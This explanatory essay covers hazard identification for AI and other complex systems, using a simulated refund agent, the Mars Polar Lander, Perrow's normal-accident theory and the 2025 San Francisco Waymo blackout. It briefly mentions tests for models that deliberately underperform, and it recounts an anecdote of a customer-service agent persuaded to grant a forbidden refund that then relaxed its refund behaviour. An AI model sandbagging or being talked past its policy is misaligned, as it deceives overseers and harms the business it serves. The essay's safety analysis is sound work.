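# Compound, cascading and multi-system AI harms that component-by-component hazard identification misses

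## What hazard identification is and where it draws the system boundary

Hazard identification is the stage of safety work at which people list the ways a system could cause harm, before it has caused any. Chemical engineers do it for plants, aviation engineers do it for aircraft, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now do it for models and products. In later stages, analysts estimate how likely and how serious each listed harm is, and engineers design safeguards against it, so a harm missing from the list gets no estimate and no safeguard.

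Most hazard lists cover the ways a single model, product or part could fail. Some harms do not fit under any single item. Two ordinary faults may happen at the same time, ten companies may rely on one supplier, or many small changes may add up to a large one. Whether the lists miss such harms depends on how people make them and what they decide before they start.

### Hazards, failure modes, scenarios and risks

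One example is the small simulated shop in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a paper on how well language models grade the work of agents. An agent here is a language model that can act through software tools as well as write text. When a customer asks for money back on an order, the shop's customer-service agent can look up the customer, the order and the refund policy, and then pay a refund, write a reply or escalate the case. Refund windows run for 14, 30 or 60 days, and some refunds carry a restocking fee. The agent should escalate if the purchase is too old, the product is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else or the shop has already refunded it.

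The refund tool checks that the order exists, that it has no earlier refund, and that the amount is above zero and within the order total. It does not check whether the order qualifies under the policy, so only the agent makes that judgement.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under bad enough conditions. The simulated shop has one as soon as it switches the agent on, because the agent can make payments that the policy forbids. A failure mode is one particular way in which one part stops doing its job, as when the policy lookup returns last year's refund window. A scenario is a sequence of conditions and events that leads from normal operation to harm. For example, the shop shortens its window from 60 days to 14, the lookup keeps returning 60, and the agent approves late refunds for a month before the accountant notices. Risk is an estimate that combines the probability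 of a harm with its severity, a definition that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes from the international safety standard.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. Safety engineers also disagree about what "hazard" means. According to Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, traditional methods treat a hazard as a source of harm that typically arises when a component fails. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a newer method for finding unsafe commands and missing feedback, defines a hazard more broadly as a system state. The broader definition fits the refund agent better because its refund tool can pay out on an ineligible order while working exactly as its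 designers intended.

### Three methods applied to the refund agent

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a parts list. The analyst takes each part in turn and writes down how it could fail, why, with what effect, and which existing controls would catch the failure. A common extension scores each failure mode for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and combines the scores into a number that ranks the rows. Part of a worksheet for the refund agent might look like this:

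| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | States a refund rule that does not exist | Customer relies on a false promise | None |
| Policy lookup | Returns an out-of-date refund window | Agent approves late refunds | None: the refund tool does not check eligibility |
| Refund tool | Pays, but the confirmation never reaches the agent | Agent assumes that payment failed and tries again | Tool rejects an order that already has a refund |
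| Order records | Show the old state for a while after a refund | The order still looks unpaid | None |

The failure in the top row has happened at real companies. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in February 2024 to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had promised a retroactive bereavement discount that did not exist. In April 2025, a support bot at the coding company Cursor made up a rule that limited each subscription to one device. The two bottom rows come from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), which lists them among four failure modes common in distributed software.

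Recent versions of FMEA for AI cover more than hardware and code. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes unclear escalation paths and people's excessive trust in automation, and for systems with several agents it adds communication failures and emergent collective behaviour. The worksheet can therefore record harms that involve more than one part. But an "emergent behaviour" row only reminds the analyst to look for such harms, and the method gives little help in finding them because it examines one part and one failure at a time.

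Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from one unwanted outcome (the "top event") back to the faults that could produce it. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and an AND gate joins causes that must all be present. The smallest combinations of faults that produce the top event are called its minimal cut sets. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) dates the first large-scale use of the technique to a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

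Let the top event be "the shop pays out money that its policy does not allow". A simple tree has three branches under an OR gate:

- the policy record is wrong;
- the agent misreads a correct record;
- a confirmation goes missing AND the order records lag, so that the agent asks again and the tool pays twice.

Neither fault in the last branch does any damage alone. If only the confirmation goes missing, the tool rejects the second request, and if only the records lag, nobody makes a second request. An FMEA worksheet lists the two faults on separate rows, where each looks mild, while the tree shows them in combination.

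Analysts can also use the tree to calculate probabilities. If the faults are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its members. When all the probabilities are small, the sum of the cut-set probabilities approximates the probability of the top event. If, to use invented figures, one confirmation in 1,000 goes missing and the records lag for long enough in one case in 100, the double payment happens once in 100,000 refunds. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and a busy sales day could easily slow the network and the database together.

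A tree can also show which failures a safeguard protects against. If the shop adds an eligibility check to the refund tool, a misreading by the agent causes a loss only if the check also fails. A wrong policy record still causes a loss if the check reads the same record.

NASA's history suggests that the choice between the two methods matters. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. The result put NASA off quantitative risk analysis, and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The handbook's foreword warns that a combination of several likely, nearly benign events is often worse for safety than a single rare mishap. Fault trees can represent such combinations, but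 only those that lead to a top event somebody has thought of. For example, a team that considers only overpayment will not draw a tree for cases where the agent wrongly turns a customer away.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the designers meant to happen. A team goes through the process step by step, pairs each parameter with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less", and looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. Applying "more" to the refund amount identifies the case where the agent fails to deduct the restocking fee. Applying "no" to payment identifies a less obvious failure, in which the agent writes that the money is on its way but never calls the refund tool. The simulated shop would not detect this failure, because its software does not process the text of replies. A team working from a parts list can easily miss it, since the reply tool and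 the refund tool both work.

HAZOP examines deviations from a stated intention, so it needs one to start from. The shop has a rule for each order but may have no intended number of refunds per month, in which case "more refunds per month" has no fixed meaning. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against HAZOP partly for this reason. They also decided against FMEA and fault trees, arguing that both focus on failed components and miss hazards that arise between working ones. A fault tree can at least combine faults across components, as the double-payment branch shows, but this does not settle whether the two methods must miss hazards between working components.

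### How AI developers identify hazards now

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly begin hazard identification with the model. Their published safety frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must apply particular safeguards. The developer then runs evaluations, or structured tests, to see whether a model has crossed a threshold.

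*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviewed this practice, citing the 2025 versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. It found that many companies concentrate on capabilities, such as helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and automating AI research. Some also cover propensities, such as a tendency to underperform deliberately on tests. The frameworks are less systematic about the setting in which a model works and the access it has.

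Aviation rules, by contrast, state their criterion directly as risk. American rules limit failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold contains no comparable probability of harm. Touzet and colleagues say that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. A model can sit below every threshold and still pay refunds twice. A clean evaluation therefore leaves most of the refund agent's hazards unexamined, though this is not a fault in frameworks that aim at catastrophic harm.

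It is less clear how developers choose which hazards to test for. Mylius examined the frameworks of four developers in 2025 and found that they mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method. Companies may do more than they publish. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds it is also unclear which hazardous events developers ought to identify in a frontier system.

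A company that deploys a product often identifies hazards through an impact assessment, which lists who could gain or lose from the product and how. In its risk framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to map effects on individuals, communities and society. Ziosi and colleagues report that an engineering standard from the IEEE, a professional body, lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among those affected by autonomous vehicles. For the refund agent, the list would include customers and the staff who receive escalated cases. Such an assessment considers much more of society than a model evaluation does, but it still covers only one product, and the guidance often doesn't specify which effects to measure.

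Organisations usually enter the findings in a risk register, a running record of identified risks. Many use a taxonomy to fill and arrange it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), for instance, sorts hazards under capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system's tools and access let it do) and areas of impact. It also uses repositories of known risks and past incidents to help identify hazards.

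Sorting a register by type of harm makes it easy to search and to divide among owners, but it can split one scenario across several rows. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses refunds, complaints overwhelm the support staff, and a hurried employee sends one customer's details to another. The register may have rows for financial loss, workload and privacy, each with a different owner, but no row for the whole sequence.

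### The boundary decides what can appear on the list

Before hazard identification begins, somebody decides where to draw the system boundary, the line between what the analyst examines and what the analyst takes as given. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) illustrates this with a desk telephone. The system could be the instrument alone, or it could include the wall socket, the lines outside, or the whole national network. A tight boundary is enough if the bell is too quiet, but the analyst has to look further out if there is static on the line. According to the handbook, the outer boundary determines how comprehensive an analysis can be. It is separate from the limit of resolution, which is the smallest part the analyst will consider.

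The simulated shop has such a boundary built in, since its escalation tool never fails. That is sensible in a test of the agent, but in a working shop a person has to read each escalated case and can fall behind. An analyst who copies the simulation's boundary assumes unlimited staff, so an overwhelmed support desk cannot appear on the hazard list, however carefully the team fills in its worksheet. Drawing the boundary around the whole shop includes the support desk but still leaves out other shops that rent the same model.

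The system boundary also has a time limit. Amla (2026), an executive at the technology services company Kyndryl, describes a customer-service agent that a customer persuaded to grant a forbidden refund. The customer left a glowing review, and the agent began to grant refunds more freely. A TinyFish blog post gives much the same account and credits it to an IBM vice-president. Neither account names the company or gives a sum, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence. A short test, or an analysis that ends with each conversation, would miss this kind of change in behaviour from one month to the next.

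A wider boundary takes more time and money to analyze. When resources run short, Vesely and colleagues advise the analyst to narrow the boundary and expect less from the results. In their study of coding agents inside an AI company, Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary at the company's edge and listed losses from the company's point of view. They acknowledged that this seems to understate the stakes for society, but judged that covering both the company and society would have made the analysis too diffuse to act on. They also expect other analysts with the same sources to draw different boundaries and find different hazards.

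There is little guidance on where to draw the system boundary for AI products that combine several vendors' parts. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list dependencies or assign responsibility for the interfaces, and they see blind spots where the parts meet.

Five kinds of scenario are especially easy to leave outside a boundary drawn around one item:

- Compound and cascading scenarios: harm that needs two or more conditions to coincide or follow closely, none sufficient alone, or that spreads as one system's failure or overload causes the next system's.
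- Shared dependency: several systems rely on the same model, supplier, dataset, service or pool of staff, so that one fault can reach them all.
- Feedback loop: a system's output changes its own later input, as the glowing review did in Amla's story.
- Slow accumulation: many small changes, each acceptable when judged alone, build up to a harm.
- Interaction between AI systems: harm comes from how the systems affect each other, whether or not any of them has failed, as might happen if customers' own agents learned which phrases win refunds from the shop's.

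## The argument that safe parts do not make a safe whole

Suppose the shop with the refund agent adds a second system, which sends a free replacement whenever a customer reports a damaged item. A customer reports a broken lamp, receives a new one, and then asks the refund agent for the money back. The order is recent, the lamp is refundable and the shop has not already refunded it, so the agent pays. The shop has now compensated the customer twice, although the replacement system, the agent and the refund tool all did what their designers intended. A competent analyst could study each of them separately without finding anything wrong.

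Safety engineers have built a general argument on cases like this one:

1. Component-focused methods look for ways in which one item could depart from its intended function.
2. Some harms need no such departure, and others need several at once.
3. The possible combinations are too many to list.
4. Therefore a complete set of component analyses can still omit serious scenarios.

The argument shows only that the older methods can miss hazards. People who use it often want to conclude more, that these methods are the wrong tools for complex systems. The claim that harm can occur without any failure is well supported, but the claims about combinations and about the methods themselves need more qualification.

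### Accidents without a failed part

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) makes the fullest case that harm can occur without failure. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers often treat as the same property. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A chemical plant can make its product reliably for years while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. Sometimes the two properties conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it does because the pressure is higher.

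Under these definitions, a part that meets its requirements has not failed, however bad the result. Leveson therefore distinguishes component failure accidents, which include multiple and cascading failures, from component interaction accidents, which can happen without any component failing.

One of her main examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor whose touchdown signal triggered the software to shut down the descent engines. Tests on similar hardware showed that the sensors also gave a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander still hung from its parachute. Lecture notes on the accident by Easterbrook (2001) put the unfolding at 1,500 metres above the surface. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the software accepted any touchdown signal that lasted for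 two consecutive readings. It then kept the false reading until the lander was close to the ground. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* reports that the software probably cut the engines at about 130 feet (40 metres), so that the lander hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour.

In Leveson's account, no part failed. The noise from the legs was normal and expected, and the software responded to it as its requirements specified. The designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

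The example is good but not perfect. This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, expresses little doubt about the cause but cannot rule out others. It is also debatable whether every part met its specification, since the software met its own requirements but violated those for the whole system. As Easterbrook explains, the system requirements said that the lander should ignore the false signals, but the software requirements did not describe the effect, and the programmers, who didn't understand it, wrote nothing to guard against it. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that the test plans did not call for a check either.

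An engineer could reasonably call this a failure of the requirements process, but the hazard would still have been hard to identify. A reviewer who checked the sensor and the software against their own specifications would have passed both.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow reached a related but gloomier conclusion after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which more than half of a reactor core melted. He set out his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His later encyclopaedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made the situation worse by following their training.

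On this theory, two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see, for instance because the parts sit close together or share a connection. The other is tight coupling, or a lack of slack. Steps cannot wait, their order cannot change, and substitutes are scarce. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can usually find someone to cover for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anybody understands them. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare.

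Perrow therefore describes accidents that begin with failures, whereas Leveson holds that accidents can happen without any. They disagree more sharply about prevention. Perrow concluded that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) find this too pessimistic in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning the addition of backup parts and safety devices.

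They accept his evidence that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, stopped the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also replace a hazardous material, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes.

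This criticism is a little unfair to Perrow, who cites the same loosening of air traffic control in his entry and lists redesign as an option. The remaining disagreement is about how much redesign can achieve without giving up the efficiency that made tight coupling attractive.

If Perrow is right, no method can produce a complete list of hazard scenarios for some systems. Dulac and colleagues concede that predicting every scenario in a complex system is usually impossible, but they do not think safety requires it. A ship needs lifeboats whatever makes it sink. Similarly, a daily cap on everything the shop gives away would limit the loss from the broken lamp and from other double payments that nobody has imagined, although someone must first identify that kind of loss.

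Perrow also concedes that accidents from component failure are vastly more frequent than the "normal accidents" his theory describes, a point that people who use the argument tend to leave out. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Challenger shuttle as normal accidents, because in each case people made large and avoidable mistakes. A team with a small budget may therefore be right to examine individual components first.

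### How many combinations there are

*Perrow's `System Accidents'*, an essay on an aviation case, offers one reply to Leveson, which is that the interface between two parts can also count as a part. A component analysis could then give each interface its own row. An ordinary worksheet could catch the lander's false signal this way, but it would grow quickly.

Each of 20 systems can pair with 19 others, and halving the product to avoid counting a pair twice gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. There are 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. Each system is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible groups of all sizes. Subtracting the empty group and the 20 single systems leaves 1,048,555 groups of two or more. The table is based on the generous assumption that an analyst needs ten minutes for each row and works 2,000 hours a year.

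| What the analyst examines | Number of rows | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single systems | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Pairs | 190 | 32 hours |
| Triples | 1,140 | 190 hours |
| All groups of two or more | 1,048,555 | 87 years |

Even this is an undercount. If each system can fail in three ways, it has four possible states, including normal working, and there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combined states. Counting the order of events, which often matters, would increase the number again.

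Vesely and colleagues agree in their 1981 handbook that listing every combination of component failures would be a "truly Herculean task". They also think it would mostly be a waste of time, because many combinations have little effect on the system or a negligible chance of happening.

Their example of a fuel system shows how many combinations of failures an analyst can safely discard. Fuel runs through two parallel pipes, each with two valves in a row, and any valve can stick open or closed. That makes 24 possible pairs of failures in different valves. In two of these pairs, both valves on the same pipe stick open, so the fuel cannot be shut off. In four, one valve on each pipe sticks closed, so no fuel arrives. The other 18 cause neither problem, as anyone who understands the piping can see.

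The same reasoning shortens the list for 20 systems. If each one exchanges data with only three others, there are 30 direct links to examine instead of 190 pairs. Working backwards from bad outcomes can shorten it further. Vesely and colleagues report that analysts drew just three fault trees for the Minuteman missile, covering an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch. Analysing those events took them through the whole system. The size of the number 1,048,555 therefore proves rather little, because nobody has to examine every group to find the dangerous ones.

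Pruning depends on knowing how the systems are connected. The shop's replacement system and its refund agent exchange no data, so an analyst who keeps only the direct links will discard that pair, even though they interact through the customer, who deals with both. The same problem arises in a physical plant in Perrow's example of parts that happen to sit close together, where a leak can damage equipment that appears on a different diagram. An analyst can add indirect routes such as customers, staff and physical proximity, but has to think of them first. The connections that nobody designed are the most likely to be missing from the map, and this is a better reason for concern than the raw count.

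### Whether the older methods look only for failures

The first premise fits FMEA, which analyzes one failure at a time. Vesely and colleagues present a separate technique for double failures but consider it feasible only for relatively simple systems.

The objection that component-based analysis misses accidents in which no part fails does not fit fault trees. The 1981 Fault Tree Handbook treats failures as only one kind of fault. It gives an example from an early battle of the American Civil War, in which General Beauregard sent an officer three messages in succession, each amending the one before. All three messengers arrived, but in the wrong order. No messenger had failed, yet the mix-up affected the battle. The handbook uses the term "command fault" for cases where a part works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. A touchdown signal sent while a lander is still 1,500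 metres up seems a fair example.

Fault trees also have a house-shaped symbol for events that people normally expect. An analyst could draw the lamp case with "shop compensates the customer twice" at the top. Below it, an AND gate would join two ordinary events, the shop sending a replacement and the shop paying a refund, so the tree would need no failures. NASA's later handbook, by Stamatelatos and colleagues, also includes human errors, software errors and the system's environment. HAZOP can also cover such cases. A team that applied the guideword "early" to the touchdown signal would have to ask what could produce it before the lander reached the ground.

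Leveson rejects FMEA outright for safety analysis, but her objection to fault trees is conditional. She calls them inadequate "if they focus on component failure". In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) also objects to a caricature of her own profession, complaining that the safety theorist Erik Hollnagel attributes to engineers a practice with little or no resemblance to what they have done for at least 70 years.

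A milder version of that complaint applies to some recent work on AI. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees for focusing on failed components, but the 1981 handbook does not describe the method that way. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue more carefully in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that control systems containing AI can create risk even when every component behaves as intended, and that many traditional methods may fail to identify that risk. Fillingham, who worked on both papers, gives a hypothetical example of an AI agent whose model, tools, permissions and human oversight all work as designed but together produce an unsafe outcome. This illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

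Carlucci and colleagues raise the stronger objection that fault trees assume a clearly identifiable triggering event, whereas people might lose control of an AI system gradually, with no such event. Vesely and colleagues lend this some support in the older handbook, where they admit that partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, are hard to model because they can take any value in a range. An analyst can get around the problem by choosing a threshold, such as "refunds exceed 8% of sales". But the tree will then leave out a slow rise to 7%, and the method doesn't help the analyst choose the threshold.

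### Method, scope and money

The JPL Special Review Board reports that a fault tree drawn up before the Mars Polar Lander's landing included a premature trigger of the touchdown sensor. This complicates the use of the lander as a case against the older methods. JPL had assembled more than 50 senior technical experts to prepare the tree after NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, while the lander was on its way. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were left with no concerns. Their final report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing.

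A fault tree did identify the scenario. The mistake came afterward, when the experts accepted a description of the software instead of a test with the false signal. A newer method might have led them to ask the same question and accept the same reassuring answer.

The project had reasons to rely on such descriptions. NASA had asked for a lander at about half the cost of its predecessor, Mars Pathfinder, though the task was at least as hard. To save money, the laboratory kept its team small and relied on Lockheed Martin's engineers and managers. The JPL Special Review Board found that the laboratory's line managers had essentially no involvement in the project. An outside panel estimated that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%, according to the Los Angeles Times. Nobody can show that the extra money would have paid for the missing test, but the loss is easier to connect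 to the budget than to the notation of fault trees.

The usual remedy for a hazard identification method that is too narrow is to widen the system boundary, and the *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows what that would require. This British ferry capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep. The officer who normally checked them had left his post early to keep the ship on schedule, and the captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light for them. The ferry was also not on its usual route. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper deck at high spring tide, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow.

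Open doors alone would not necessarily have sunk the ship. Leveson notes that a sister ship had once crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge safely with its doors open. The *Herald*'s speed, the shallow water and an undivided car deck also contributed. In her analysis, which follows the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, different people had made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable, each reasonable given the information they had. Rasmussen thought that an analyst working back from the accident could easily identify how such decisions combined, but that people in separate departments very likely would not. A fault tree for "ferry capsizes" could have included all of these conditions, but drawing it in advance would have required someone whose job covered the harbour and the timetable as well as the ship.

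Incentives also affect how people respond to a hazard once it is found. In 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor gave way, taking control cables with it. The pilot landed safely. Leveson recounts that federal investigators and engineers at a subcontractor recommended changes to the aircraft's design. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, instead blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and settled for a fix to stop handlers from forcing the door. Almost two years later, when the interaction between the door, the floor and the cables was already known, the same sequence destroyed a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris and killed 346 people.

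Perrow gives an example from insurance. A large reinsurer found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by avoiding claims, so it hired more traders and cut its staff of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors had too little time to rate each property properly, and the company encouraged them to sign up risky ones, so better inspection methods would have made little difference.

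The best-supported part of the argument is therefore about practice. Organisations tend to analyse what one team controls and, where its responsibility ends, to accept assurances from whoever is responsible for the next part. Changing the method of analysis does not change this. Vesely and colleagues warned in 1981 that analysts can mistake form for substance and merely fill in worksheets, and that it is foolhardy for one person to attempt a complex system alone. Both warnings would also apply to any newer technique if a company left it to a single analyst with a deadline.

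FMEA is poorly suited to finding harmful combinations. Fault trees and HAZOP can record harm that arises between working parts, but neither routinely makes the analyst ask what happens when two systems both do their jobs. The shop's analyst could draw the fault tree for the broken lamp in a few minutes, but only after imagining a customer who asks for both the replacement and the refund.

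## Compound and cascading scenarios: the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

The broken lamp was a small compound scenario because the loss required both a replacement and a refund. The conditions in a compound scenario can occur together, or one can follow another before the system has recovered.

In a cascade, one system's failure or overload causes the next system to fail or become overloaded. If the refund agent wrongly turned away hundreds of customers, their complaints could overwhelm the support desk. Customers who couldn't get through might then call their banks to dispute the charges, and the banks' phone lines would slow down too.

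The conditions in a compound scenario need not cause one another. In a cascade, each overload or failure causes the next, and one initial fault may be enough to start it. An analyst can test for a compound scenario by removing one condition and asking whether the harm would still occur. To test for a cascade, the analyst asks whether each system would still have failed if the one before it had worked normally. Some events meet both tests, including the December 2025 blackout that stranded driverless taxis across San Francisco.

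### Four ways for conditions to combine

Climate scientists have a useful vocabulary for compound scenarios, since many weather disasters need more than one ingredient. Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues (2020), in *A typology of compound climate and weather events*, use "compound event" for any combination of drivers or hazards that contributes to risk for society or the environment. Their definition is looser than the one above because it doesn't require each hazard to be insufficient alone. A hurricane does plenty of damage by itself, and another one a week later does more. They distinguish four types:

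| Type | How the conditions combine | Weather example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned | An existing condition makes a later hazard worse | A warm spring brings maple trees into leaf early, and a late frost damages the new leaves |
| Multivariate | Several hazards together cause one impact | Heavy rain swells a river while a storm surge raises the sea at its mouth |
| Temporally compounding | Hazards follow one another in the same region | Repeated heavy rain raises Lago Maggiore, on the Swiss-Italian border, until it floods |
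| Spatially compounding | Hazards in several connected places add up | Drought hits maize in North America, South Africa and north-east Brazil in the same period |

In some of these examples, a single background condition contributes to all the hazards. One low-pressure system can bring both the rain and the storm surge, and the climate pattern El Niño can bring drought to three continents. Multiplying the hazards' separate probabilities would then underestimate the chance that they occur together, as with the refund agent's double payment. The journal version, *A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events*, also acknowledges that some events will fit more than one type.

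### What happened on 20 December

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. That was nearly a third of the customers of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo built its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a human remote assistant to confirm that it can safely go. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis, Waymo (2026) said that the car waits for a reply and usually gets one promptly.

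According to the filing, some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except in the few areas still without power.

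Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They logged 1,593 stoppages, nearly two per vehicle. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), counted at least 63 retrievals. Its summary also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and many cars stopped more than once.

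The number of stoppages may overstate the problem. Waymo points out that some were unrelated to dark signals, and that its cars also stop for congested merges and other people's erratic driving. But the 96% figure may understate the disruption, because a car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove away would count as resolved without retrieval. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that Waymo initially withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo still declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

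*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's account. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one staff member stayed on the line for 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about that car at 5:46 pm, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

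The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The city concedes that it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and the large majority of calls did not involve autonomous vehicles.

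The backlog that Waymo describes cannot explain every obstruction. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation arrived at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the backlog, and had to spend time moving a Waymo that was blocking traffic. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, also told the hearing that problems with the fleet began almost immediately.

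The backlog probably needed at least four conditions: a widespread power cut, a large fleet, a rule that made cars wait for confirmation, and too few people to confirm. Three days later, Waymo said in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had adopted the confirmation rule early in its deployment and that the rule had worked in smaller outages.

The evening's failures also cascaded. The fire knocked out the traffic lights, cars' requests for help at the dark signals overloaded the remote assistants, and the cars waiting for answers delayed buses and an ambulance. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the first-responder hotline. The city used that hotline to get stranded cars moved, so it got slower answers when it had the most cars to move.

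All four types from the climate typology apply. The precondition was that the fleet had outgrown its confirmation rule before the fire started. Dark traffic signals, holiday traffic and power cuts at Waymo's own facilities then occurred together. New requests arrived before the assistants had dealt with earlier ones, and cars across a large part of the city relied on the same assistants. A hazard list for a single car is most likely to omit this shared reliance, since it would describe one car at one intersection.

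### Why a test of one car would pass

Suppose an engineer tests one car at one dark signal. The car stops, gives way and, if unsure, sends a confirmation request to an assistant. The assistant has little else to do and replies at once, and the car crosses. The engineer could repeat this a hundred times, one car at a time, and get the same result. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout.

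A failure modes worksheet for the car might well include the row "assistant replies late", with the effect "car waits at the intersection". That effect looks mild for one car, but the worksheet has no obvious place to record how many other cars are requesting help at the same moment. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once.

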